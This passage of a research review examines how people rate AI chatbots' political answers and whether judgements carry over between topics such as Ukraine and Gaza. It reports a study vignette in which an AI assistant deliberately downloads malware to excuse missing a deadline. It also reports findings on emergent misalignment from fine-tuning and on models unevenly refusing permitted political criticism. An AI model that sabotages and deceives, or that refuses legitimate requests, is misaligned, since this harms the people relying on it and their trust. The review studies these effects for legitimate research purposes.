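This makes it harder to apply the 28% to a rating study. In a conversation, a suspicious person raises objections and the chatbot answers them, so the warning changes what the chatbot writes as well as how people read it. Our rater judges a finished answer and can't argue with it. Her suspicion might lead her to rate the answer lower, or to read it more carefully and find it better than she expected.

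The effect doesn't seem limited to strong partisans. It didn't differ significantly between strong and weak partisans, or between people who trusted AI more or less beforehand. Among people who received no information, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings raised this suspicion in both parties, and the gap between them was no longer statistically significant.

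### When a chatbot's party and its opinion don't match

In the warning experiment, people could not verify the chatbot's politics. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) gave people a chatbot that openly belonged to a party and took a position. The participants were 1,983 Americans recruited online who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They were younger and more likely to have a degree than partisans in a large national election survey.

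In a September 2025 experiment, each participant chose a political issue that mattered to them, wrote down their position, and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. Researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other one and, separately, to agree or disagree with the participant. For example, a Democrat who opposed American tariff policy might talk with a "Republican" chatbot that also opposed it.

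The table shows how satisfied people were with the conversation and how much they trusted AI afterwards, compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their view. The numbers are points on the study's scales.

| Chatbot | Satisfaction | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Own party, disagrees | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.71 | −0.26 |

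People's satisfaction with a chatbot depends mostly on whether it agrees with them. Disagreement lowered satisfaction by 0.80 points when the chatbot belonged to the participant's own party and by 0.43 points (0.71 − 0.28) when it belonged to the other party. When the chatbot disagreed, its party made little difference to satisfaction.

Trust follows a different pattern. Participants trusted a chatbot from their own party less after it disagreed with them, but they trusted one from the other party about 0.19 points more after it disagreed. Judging by the standard errors, that 0.19-point difference is probably too large to be chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between a chatbot's party and its opinion can undermine trust.

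The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and "trust" may have little to do with politics here. Participants thought the mismatched chatbots represented their parties less accurately. Someone who hears a Democratic opinion from a supposedly Republican chatbot could conclude that the AI is bad at playing a Republican. That judgement of competence wouldn't apply to an ordinary chatbot that claims no party. The study also had no chatbot without a party for comparison, so the results don't show whether a politically matched chatbot gains trust or the others lose it.

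Still, the result raises the possibility that a chatbot could lose a rater's trust by taking stances that don't fit one party, even if the rater agrees with them. In American polls, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to favor cutting aid to Ukraine, and are much more sympathetic to Israel. A rater who reads an answer against arming Ukraine may take the chatbot for a Republican, and then be surprised when it argues for sending less aid to Israel. That surprise might lower the rater's trust even if they agreed with both answers. This is a guess, since nobody in the experiment had to infer a chatbot's party from its answer on another issue.

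The result also depends on which question raters are asked. If a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, a study that asked how satisfied they were with it would find higher satisfaction, while one that asked about trust in AI would find lower trust. "I approve of this AI response" is presumably closer to satisfaction because it is about one answer, but a rater who thinks the chatbot is unreliable might withhold approval for that reason.

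The conversations didn't detectably make people's own positions more or less extreme, but they did affect how people felt about the parties. Compared with talking to a like-minded chatbot from their own party, talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them made people feel 4.3 points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale. By the same comparison, a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them made them feel 2.3 points cooler towards their own party. So people generalised, at least briefly, from one artificial partisan to the party's real supporters. When the researchers surveyed most of the participants again at least four weeks later, these differences in warmth had disappeared. The researchers didn't report whether the loss of trust in AI had lasted.

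### Rating answers without knowing who wrote them

Most evaluations try to prevent such associations by hiding the source of each answer. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall hid the sources in the slant project that the Polarization Research Lab reported on. The project used answers from 24 models on 30 political topics.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Averaged across everyone, the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's, which people saw as roughly neutral.

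Hiding the names limits source spillover, because people can't bring in what they already think of OpenAI or Elon Musk. Comparing answers in pairs gives some further protection. Suppose a participant dislikes AI in general and marks every answer down by the same amount, g. If the two answers would otherwise have scored a and b, the difference between them is

(a − g) − (b − g) = a − b,

and her dislike of AI drops out. It wouldn't drop out if she thought she recognised one of the models and marked down only that one.

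A model's reputation can be far from how people judge its answers. Musk has complained about "woke" AI, yet Harrison reports that participants rated models from his company xAI as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models available by late summer 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was rated the most left-leaning of all, as Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*. Participants might have judged the same words differently if they had known they were reading Grok. A Democrat who dislikes Musk, for example, could have found a right-wing slant in them or been pleasantly surprised.

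The repeat also showed the agreement effect. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher in quality than the other party and independents did. But all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones. Hall takes this as evidence that Americans on the whole don't want an AI that echoes their politics.

That may be right, but the two judgements may not be independent. A participant who dislikes an answer, for example because it is badly written, may call it both slanted and poor. The researchers got better evidence by changing the answers. When they instructed models to take a neutral stance, people saw less slant and rated the answers more highly. But neutral answers may also be better in ways unrelated to slant. Harrison describes one about the death penalty that acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments on both sides.

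To learn about spillover from a study like this, we would want to know whether participants who see a strong left-wing slant in an answer on one subject also see it in the next answer, on another subject. Harrison and Hall report averages by company, model and party, which don't show this. The Polarization Research Lab has made the data available for download, so anyone could calculate the correlations if the file links each judgement to the person who made it.

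A high correlation wouldn't be enough to show spillover, though. Some people see a left-wing slant on every topic, and would do so even if they judged each one in a different year. A better test would be whether people judge an answer more harshly just after reading a very slanted one than just after reading a neutral one. But even this test might show nothing if participants assumed that every answer came from a different model.

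### Blaming every AI for what one did

Hiding the names of AI systems prevents spillover only if people care which system wrote an answer. Bonomi found that a stance on abortion stopped affecting support for a trade deal when the two statements came from different people. AI systems may be harder to separate, because people tend to treat them as a group.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested this with two experiments on Americans. In the first, 720 people read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would give it an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and everyone carried on working.

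Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to behave immorally in various ways, and how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to do so. The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. The table shows how much the sabotage raised these ratings. Dividing the effect on the group by the effect on the individual roughly indicates how much of the blame carried over.

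| Who misbehaved | Effect on that assistant | Group | Effect on the group | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human | 2.63 | Human assistants | 0.82 | 31% |
| AI called Ezal | 2.79 | All AIs | 1.10 | 39% |
| Human called Ezal | 2.88 | All humans | 0.10 | 3% |

People who read about one AI thought worse of all AIs, while those who read about one human hardly changed their view of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as much more alike than humans.

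The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because everyone has met thousands of people and learns almost nothing about the rest from one more saboteur. Few people know much about how AI systems behave when nobody is watching, so a single case can reasonably change their minds. In the first experiment, where the groups were narrower, the sabotage also made people think worse of human assistants in general. Opinions of chatbots in general fell more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

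Judging one AI by another may be even more reasonable on politics. If nearly all models seem to lean left, as they did to participants in the slant study, a person who finds ChatGPT too left-wing can fairly expect the next chatbot to lean the same way. Even if she is right about the chatbot, that expectation could distort her rating of a particular answer by leading her to mark it down for a slant it doesn't have.

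DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment offers some evidence of this kind of generalisation about politics. The stronger warning about ChatGPT lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, about a third of its effect on how persuasive people found ChatGPT itself. But the question was about chatbots "like ChatGPT", so many people may have answered it with ChatGPT in mind. The warning text also began by describing "large language models like ChatGPT", so readers had reason to apply it more widely.

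Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, about mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than an official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials. So people seem to generalise from incompetence as well as from wrongdoing.

A one-sided answer about Ukraine is much milder than sabotage, and reasonable people disagree about whether it is a fault at all, so the shares in the table are a poor guide to how much political annoyance with one chatbot would carry over to another. The participants also read a story and never used the assistant. The researchers excluded 16% of recruits from the first experiment and 21% from the second, mostly for incomplete answers or failed attention and comprehension checks, so the results describe fairly attentive readers.

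Even so, they weaken the assumption that anonymous answers are safe from spillover. Our rater may not know or care whether the chatbot that annoyed her about Ukraine also wrote the answer about Israel. If she has decided that "AI is biased", she can mark down the second answer either way. Telling her that the two answers came from different systems might reduce her grudge less than telling her they came from different people would.

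### What the company does

People can also dislike a chatbot for what its maker does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million each to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, and Leading the Future, which campaigns against AI regulation, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The QuitGPT campaign asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions in protest. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, describes it as youth-led and driven by worries about OpenAI's power and influence.

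Everything-PR reports that by June 2026 QuitGPT was claiming 700,000 pledges to cancel. QuitGPT's organisers also say they have inspired "millions of people" to delete ChatGPT, a claim they make on *Bleeding the Future*, a site they set up to oppose Leading the Future. Both figures come from the campaign, which has an interest in reporting large numbers. Some people who pledged may not have cancelled, and some who did leave may have wanted to switch to a rival anyway.

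Even reliable figures wouldn't show whether people think ChatGPT's answers have got worse. The allied campaign Resist and Unsubscribe calls ChatGPT "Trump's biggest tech donor" and accuses it of helping ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Neither complaint is about what the chatbot writes, so a person can refuse to pay for ChatGPT and still admire its answers.

The best experimental evidence comes from comparing DiGiuseppe and Robison's two warnings, because only the stronger one mentioned Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party. All of these statements were true, which shows how easily the same company can look hostile to either side.

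The stronger warning seems to have added little. People who saw it ended up about 0.07 points further from the economists' view, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those who saw the milder one. The 95% interval, calculated from the study's standard errors, is roughly −0.09 to 0.24, so the true difference could be zero or almost as large as the effect of the milder warning. Even the 0.07-point difference may have nothing to do with Altman, because the stronger warning also said that the skew in the training data "causes" slanted answers, while the milder one said it "may cause" them.

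People had just read that the chatbot was biased against them, so they already had a reason to be suspicious when they learned of the donations. The donations might matter more on their own, and an experiment that mentioned only them would be a better test. Brockman's gifts are also far larger than Altman's, and the survey ended in early January 2026, before much of the publicity about QuitGPT.

When people judge an AI system's answer about a war, the company's involvement in war could matter more than its donations. In September 2026 the Pentagon was giving three million military and civilian workers access to versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to...*). Its platform already offered Google's Gemini. Because of this, someone who opposes American military involvement abroad might distrust even a balanced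 answer from ChatGPT about arming Israel, while someone who admires the armed forces might trust it more. Neither reaction would appear in an evaluation that hides the models' names.

Boycotts can also distort the ratings that companies collect from their own users. Suppose ChatGPT had 100 users who rated its political answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If 90 of them gave an average rating of 0.6 and the other 10 gave an average of 0.3, the overall average would be 0.57. If those 10 then left in protest at a donation, the average would rise to 0.60, although neither the answers nor anyone's opinion of them had changed.

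## Where the comparison with citizens fails for AI models

If an American politician wants to stop arming Ukraine, people who know the politician's party can make a fair guess about the politician's view of Israel. Our rater may make a similar guess about a chatbot after reading one answer. That guess is riskier, because a model can look moderate on average while its answers lean strongly left on one subject and strongly right on another, and some of those answers change with the wording or language of the question. But in one way models' positions are more tightly connected than people's. Training a model on one narrow subject can shift its answers on many others, whereas the op-eds that Coppock and Green tested changed people's opinions only on the subjects they covered.

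### Strong views behind a moderate average

In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. They told the models to answer as a member of Congress on 495 congressional bills, as a judge on 59 Supreme Court cases, and as a voter on 46 questions from a large voter survey.

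How moderate the models look depends on the comparison. On the main partisan dimension of congressional voting, they fall between the two parties. On a second dimension, usually interpreted as civil rights and social justice, the median model is more liberal than 86% of congressional Democrats. Compared with ordinary voters, most models resemble strong Democrats.

The researchers also broke down eight models' answers by issue. GPT-4o's answers were close to those of strong Democrats on nearly every issue. Mistral Nemo's were strongly liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and the police, so anyone predicting its answer on guns from its answer on abortion would guess wrong. Other models were conservative on different issues, such as DeepSeek on government spending and Grok on climate.

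To measure this, Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then calculated the variance of each model's and each voter's answers. With only these two scores,

variance = 1 − m²,

where m is the average score. The median voter's variance was about 0.8, which means that roughly 72% of that voter's answers were on one side. Strong partisans averaged 0.6, or about 82% on one side. The typical model was about as consistent as a strong partisan, and even the most consistent one was less consistent than about 12% of voters. Legislators and judges were far more consistent than the models.

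So a typical model's answer to one question predicts its other answers somewhat better than a typical voter's does. But these models were playing a role, several newer generations have since replaced them, and none of the seven named issue areas concerns foreign policy. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of 43 models, found that most lean left or centre-left on polarised subjects such as abortion. It treated foreign policy separately, as a less polarised subject on which models differ in how much they engage.

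Offsetting views also matter for a model's users. In an experiment with 1,500 Americans, Aldahoul and colleagues had some participants discuss a policy with a chatbot whose answers were extreme on that subject. The discussion made them about five percentage points more likely to take the chatbot's side. A model with offsetting views could therefore push the same user left on one issue and right on another. Each participant answered questions on four subjects, and the researchers assumed the subjects were too different for information about one to affect answers on the next.

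### Ukraine, Gaza and less famous disputes

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) put 24 political questions to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek. They worded each question three ways and counted the majority answer as the model's stance. The table covers seven of the questions about wars and territory.

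| Question | Stances of the nine models | Models whose answer changed with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which side is justified, Israel or Palestine? | 9 Palestine | 1 |
| Which side is justified, Russia or Ukraine? | 9 Ukraine | 2 |
| Who owns Crimea? | 8 Ukraine, 1 Russia | 1 |
| Is China's position in the South China Sea justified? | 8 no, 1 yes | 1 |
| Is China justified in governing Tibet? | 6 no, 3 yes | 4 |
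| Who is justified over the Kuril Islands? | 7 Japan, 2 Russia | 4 |
| Who is justified over Kashmir? | 8 India, 1 unclear | 8 |

All nine models favoured both Ukraine and the Palestinians, so there is no variation from which to measure static constraint. Someone who guessed that a chatbot favouring Ukraine would also favour the Palestinians would have been right every time, but would have been just as accurate without knowing its stance on Ukraine.

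Where models differ, a model's stance on one issue can be a poor predictor of its stance on another. DeepSeek, which comes from a Chinese company, gave answers that favored China on all five questions about Chinese conduct, but its answers favored Ukraine, as the American models' answers did.

The wording column suggests that a single answer is better evidence on some conflicts than on others. Models' stances on Ukraine and Gaza were mostly stable, perhaps because so much has been written about both wars. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models changed their answer when the researchers rephrased the question, so one answer is weak evidence even of how the same model will next answer on Kashmir.

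These results show which side a model favours when someone presses it to choose. Many of the questions listed two options, such as Russia and Ukraine, whereas a chatbot answering an ordinary question can describe both sides without choosing. The questions also concern who is right, not who should get weapons. A model that sides with Ukraine and the Palestinians might favour arming Ukraine and sending less to Israel, or it might oppose sending weapons to anyone. Our rater read two answers that leaned against military aid, and she could learn little from either about which sides the chatbot favours.

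Alali and colleagues then tried to change the stances. Adding a short argument for the other side changed 45 of 216 stances. Translating the question into a local language had a larger effect. Among the seven models that could handle the translations, it changed 30 of 126 stances (24%), while the opposing argument changed 27 of 168 (16%). For example, when asked about the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish. The comparison favors translation, though, because stances on disputes between countries with different languages had two chances to change.

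Neither method changed any of those seven models' answers on who is justified in the war in Ukraine. Eight of the nine models did change their answer at least once on whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land, but this may not always mean they changed sides. One of the reworded questions asked whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a model could consistently say yes to both.

### The same statements in 112 languages

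Counting only the times a model changes sides misses changes in how strongly it supports a side. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash score their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten from each side's point of view. Chupilkin repeated this ten times in each of 112 languages and calculated a balance that could range from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian).

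The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. It was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. This fits Alali and colleagues' finding that asking about Ukraine in Russian makes the answers less favourable to Ukraine without reversing them.

Chupilkin also matched the languages to countries. In 35 countries with polling data, the public tended to view Russia more favourably where the balance leaned more toward Russia (r = 0.57). Among 41 donors, those with a more Russia-leaning balance tended to give less aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (r = −0.71). This may be because wartime propaganda in each language ended up in the text that companies use to train models, though Chupilkin did not trace any particular text.

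Weak comprehension may explain part of the pattern. Models probably understand Sango less well than Swedish, and a model that only partly understands a statement may give it a score near the middle. That would move the balance towards zero and look like sympathy for Russia. The translations could also be poor, since Chupilkin checked them only automatically. But models are trained on plenty of Russian and Mandarin, so weak comprehension is unlikely to explain the results in those languages.

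Some models agree with almost anything, which is another possible source of error. To correct for this, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, paired each statement about tensions between the United States and China with its reverse and flipped the sign of the second score. A model that agrees with both "China is right" and "America is right" then totals zero, while a model with a real lean agrees with one, rejects the other and gets a nonzero total. Even with this correction, every model leaned more towards China in Mandarin. The model's developer, the language and the subject mattered about equally.

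No one seems to have done the same for two wars at once. If a researcher repeated Chupilkin's exercise with statements about Gaza, the 112 languages would provide the variation that nine models with identical stances could not. We could then see whether the languages that make answers friendlier to Russia also make them friendlier to Israel. Neither Chupilkin nor Alali and colleagues asked about Taiwan or the 2026 war with Iran, so those are gaps too.

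### Close to Russia at the United Nations

A model's overall position can also mislead. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted since 1946. GPT-5 supported 97% of them, Gemini 89%, Claude Sonnet 78% and DeepSeek 38%. Chupilkin then applied a method that political scientists use for governments, which gives more weight to the votes that best separate countries. On votes since 2001, this method placed GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet closer to Russia than to any other permanent member of the Security Council, and all four models furthest from the United States.

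In the language study, newer models from the same three companies leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages, although a rater who heard the UN result might expect GPT to take Russia's side. One reason for the difference is that the UN data leave out emergency special sessions, where the Assembly passed its main resolutions on the invasion. Most of the remaining resolutions concern matters such as the right to food, decolonisation and disarmament. Models tend to endorse these in principle, and Russia often votes for them while the United States votes against. Chupilkin warns that a model can be close to Russia overall and still differ sharply from it on Ukraine.

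The result also depends on the method. A simpler score that counts how often two parties vote alike puts the same three models closest to China, because both China and the models support most resolutions that pass.

### One name for many answers

When people talk about what "ChatGPT" thinks, they are using one name for many versions, each of which gives many different answers. An update doesn't always change which side a model takes. GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same side on all 24 of Alali and colleagues' questions. But in the comparison with the Supreme Court, the smallest Llama model sided more often with the conservative justices, while other Llama models sided more often with the liberals.

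A model's answers can also depend on the user. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) scored how consistently models give the same facts to people from different demographic groups. Scores varied most between models on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, from 0.49 to 0.92, though the lowest score belongs to a Mistral model that sometimes returned empty or invalid answers. Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that models adapt to whoever seems to be asking.

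Public chatbots vary further because companies add their own instructions and often let the model search the web. A chatbot that searches before answering can change its answer about a war from one day to the next just because the news has changed. Chupilkin and Alali et al. sent their questions through programming interfaces rather than public chatbots, so their results may not match what users see.

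A politician also words things differently for different audiences, but journalists compare the speeches. Two people who ask a chatbot about Ukraine in different languages will rarely compare the answers, and each may reasonably believe they know its stance.

### Training on one subject and testing others

Researchers can test a model for dynamic constraint by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

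Interest in the subject grew after Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment" in 2025. They trained models on insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code. Chen, He and colleagues had found a similar effect with political views in 2024, in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about one of six subjects, after removing questions that touched on the other five. The models' answers on the other subjects generally moved in the same direction. After training on right-leaning answers about race, for example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science. Training on as few as 100 examples shifted answers on other subjects.

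Those training answers were openly partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 much milder answers about economics. These were dry and academic, leaned towards free markets or towards government intervention, and mentioned no parties or politicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on right-leaning answers shifted an average of 0.19 to the right on other political and cultural subjects, and the model trained on left-leaning answers shifted 0.17 to the left. Training on just 50 workplace advice answers that emphasized diversity and inclusion produced a leftward shift almost as large.

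Coppock and Green estimated that at most about 6% of a change in people's views on one issue carried over to others. For GPT-4.1, the share must be more than 19%. Training shifted its answers on the other subjects by an average of 0.19, and it must have shifted the economics answers by less than 1, the full length of the scale.

How far a change spreads depends on the model and the questions. GPT-4.1 may be an unusually strong case, since the average shifts in Gemma-3, a smaller model, were only 0.04 and 0.09. GPT-4.1's partisan score on a separate set of ordinary survey questions also moved little, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

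Graham and colleagues also asked the models about literal directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose the "right" options (including clockwise and starboard) 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after training on right-wing economics and fell to 42% after training on left-wing economics. A belief about taxes is no reason to turn right at a fork, so part of the spread must come from loose associations between words rather than from one opinion supporting another.

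Training can also change a model's political answers without pushing them in a clear direction. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained to support particular sports teams. Their answers to nine political questions became more scattered and sometimes changed a lot, but didn't become more liberal or conservative overall.

### Looking for the connection inside the model

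Researchers can't observe a person's belief system directly, but they can look inside a model. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a model on each of six subjects and compared the activity of their neurons, the small units that do the model's calculations. About 4% of neurons, which the researchers call general political neurons, differed between the left and right versions on all six subjects. Under 1%, which they call topic-specific, differed on only some.

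They then copied neuron activity from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it was writing. Copying the general neurons' activity moved the original's answers to the right on every subject, while copying a topic-specific group's activity mostly affected that group's subject.

This is more direct evidence for a shared mechanism than any survey could provide. But preventing the general neurons from changing during training reduced the spread by only 20% on average, so most of it must happen in other ways or through neurons that the method missed.

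### Is it fair to compare training with an op-ed?

Training a model is not very similar to showing a person an op-ed. A participant in Coppock and Green's main experiment read one op-ed once. Graham and colleagues trained the model on 200 examples four times each, so it practiced giving answers with the same slant 800 times. A closer human equivalent would be someone who takes a job at a think tank and spends months writing its replies to the public. We might well expect that person's opinions to change on other subjects too.

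Putting text in a model's prompt is closer than training to giving someone an op-ed, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Graham and colleagues tried this with five of the training examples. On economics, the examples produced most of the shift that training had. They had much less effect on other subjects, and the right-leaning examples had little effect on most of them. Much of the gap between people and models may therefore exist because training is more like practising than reading.

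Even this test differs from Coppock and Green's, because the prompt described the examples as showing how the model had answered before and how it should answer, rather than giving it an argument to consider. It would be fairer to put their op-eds in the prompt and ask the model their 16 questions.

For people who rate chatbots, training is still the more important case, because their ratings may feed into it. If a developer uses ratings of answers about Ukraine to make a model's answers less favorable to arming Ukraine, the experiments suggest that its answers about Israel could change too, even if nobody rated them. This is a guess, since Chen, Graham, Zhang and their colleagues mostly studied domestic and cultural subjects, and developers train on far more varied data. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data, the left-leaning version kept about half of its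 shift on other subjects, and the right-leaning version kept a clear shift on only two of ten subjects.

### Neutrality rules and uneven refusals

Parties and critics push citizens and politicians to hold consistent sets of opinions, whereas developers and governments push models to give neutral answers. The White House's 2025 requirement for contractors is one source of this pressure on models. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on companies that train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in reply to factual questions.

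If an AI model follows a neutrality rule, its answer about one conflict should reveal less about how it will answer on another. When the rule works, both answers are balanced and show no lean. If it works on most subjects but fails on Ukraine, the cause may be specific to Ukraine, such as the texts about it that the model learned from. A slanted answer from a model may therefore reflect only a gap in its training, rather than the kind of general outlook that usually explains a politician's slant.

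Uneven caution can also look like a political stance. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from five companies. The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders when the country concerned permits such criticism, and 34% when it restricts it. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked about Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, but wrote the flyer when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles.

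The Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain why it refused. When models advised against protesting against a restrictive government, they tended to mention the danger to protesters rather than anything good about the government. But a user sees only the outcome, so if a chatbot declined to write a flyer against Vladimir Putin and then wrote one against Benjamin Netanyahu, many people would conclude that it supports Russia and opposes Israel, when it might only be more cautious about one country's laws.

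A single user can seldom spot such unevenness, because doing so requires carefully comparing two answers. In an example from *Poli-Bias* (2026), a Mistral model answered two versions of a legal question about an invented war crime in the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The answers began almost identically and differed only later.

### Simulated citizens are too consistent

Researchers also use models in place of people. They tell a model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old white man who is a strong Republican, and repeat this with many profiles to create an artificial public. This method is tempting for studying spillover because it is cheap and lets researchers ask about any number of wars.

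*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared publics simulated by language models with respondents to three American surveys, one of them the control group of an op-ed experiment by Coppock and colleagues. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the simulated people as among the real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated people's answers. Nearly all the simulated people behave like committed ideologues, unlike the voters Converse studied.

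The newest and most capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, exaggerated the most. This may be partly because it answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, while the other models answered them one at a time. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its later ones more consistent with them.

Earlier we estimated from party differences that the correlation between wanting to cut aid to Ukraine and siding with Israel is about 0.17 among Americans. If simulated publics exaggerated this link as much as they exaggerate links between views on domestic issues, the correlation would be between 0.27 and 0.78. At the top of that range, a researcher would conclude that a person's view of one war largely determines their view of the other.

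Some common remedies hide the problem. Making the model's answers more random, or telling it that real people hold mixed views, lowers the correlations, but mainly because each simulated person then answers less reliably. By the earlier formula for measurement error, halving the reliability of both answers halves the observed correlation. If simulated people's underlying opinions were correlated twice as strongly as real people's, but their answers were half as reliable, the observed correlation would match that of real people.

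The error shows up when researchers ask the same questions twice. Over ten days, real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases. With these remedies, simulated people based on the model Qwen switched in 15% to 18% of cases, although nothing had happened to change their answers. In a study of two wars, this switching would look like a lot of real opinion change.

Bang and colleagues' own solution is to give each simulated person stable quirks, such as being somewhat more conservative on taxes than fellow Democrats. Simulated people who pay little attention to politics get more quirks. With Qwen, this lowered the correlation between unrelated issues in the op-ed survey to 1.1 times the human level and kept answers about as stable as people's. It worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, where a simple instruction to hold mixed views sometimes came closer to the human pattern.

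Simulated people also overreact to what they read. News stories framed to highlight an issue moved real respondents' opinions on that issue by about 0.10 standard deviations, but moved simulated respondents based on Qwen by 0.64, and by 0.39 to 0.48 even with the added quirks. The simulation got the relative sizes of the effects roughly right, so it might help predict which message will have the largest effect, but it would be a poor way to find out whether spillover between two wars is large enough to matter.

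The problem also appears outside party politics. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate the link between believing misinformation and sharing it. Models seem to have learned how opinions and behaviour are supposed to fit together, and their answers follow that pattern more closely than people's do.

### Models as raters

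A model can also do our rater's job of scoring the slant of other models' answers. Different judges often agree. When Graham and colleagues had models from three other providers score the same answers, the shifts they measured correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the original judge's. In Alali and colleagues' study, human checkers accepted 58 of 60 labels, but deciding which side an answer takes is easier than deciding how slanted it is.

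Judges can agree without being neutral. If every judge places the centre slightly too far left, their scores can still correlate at 0.99. As Chupilkin points out, averaging several judges' scores doesn't remove an error they share. The choice of judge can also matter a great deal. In the UN study, replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek as the judge reduced the share of resolutions supported by almost 60 percentage points.

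A model judge has one advantage over a person, because a researcher can erase its memory by starting a new conversation for each answer. The answer on Ukraine then can't affect the score for the answer on Israel, as it could if both went into the same conversation to save money. A researcher could score the same answer on Israel both ways, and a consistent difference between the two scores would be spillover similar to our rater's grudge.

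## What to expect when people rate one AI system's answers on two wars

Nobody seems to have asked some people to rate an AI system's answer about Israel on its own and others to rate the same answer after reading one about Ukraine. But the experiments on op-eds, politicians and chatbots allow a rough guess at the result.

In the table, the first answer is about Ukraine and the second about Gaza. Approval runs from 0 to 100, so each step on the five-point scale equals 25 points. Every size depends on at least one assumed number, and the last three are little more than informed guesses.

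| What raters see | Expected approval of the answer on Gaza | Result that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, leaning towards the Palestinians | 2.9 points higher among pro-Russian than pro-Ukrainian raters (assuming a 30-point agreement effect) | The gap is just as large among raters with the same view on Gaza |
| Two answers, the first of which changes raters' minds about Ukraine | Changes by less than 0.5 points (assuming 6% of the change carries over) | Changes by 2 points or more, in opposite directions for answers with opposite leans |
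| Two answers from one named model, and raters disagree with the first | 7 points lower than if they had seen it alone (assumed, range 3 to 10) | A drop clearly smaller than 3 points |
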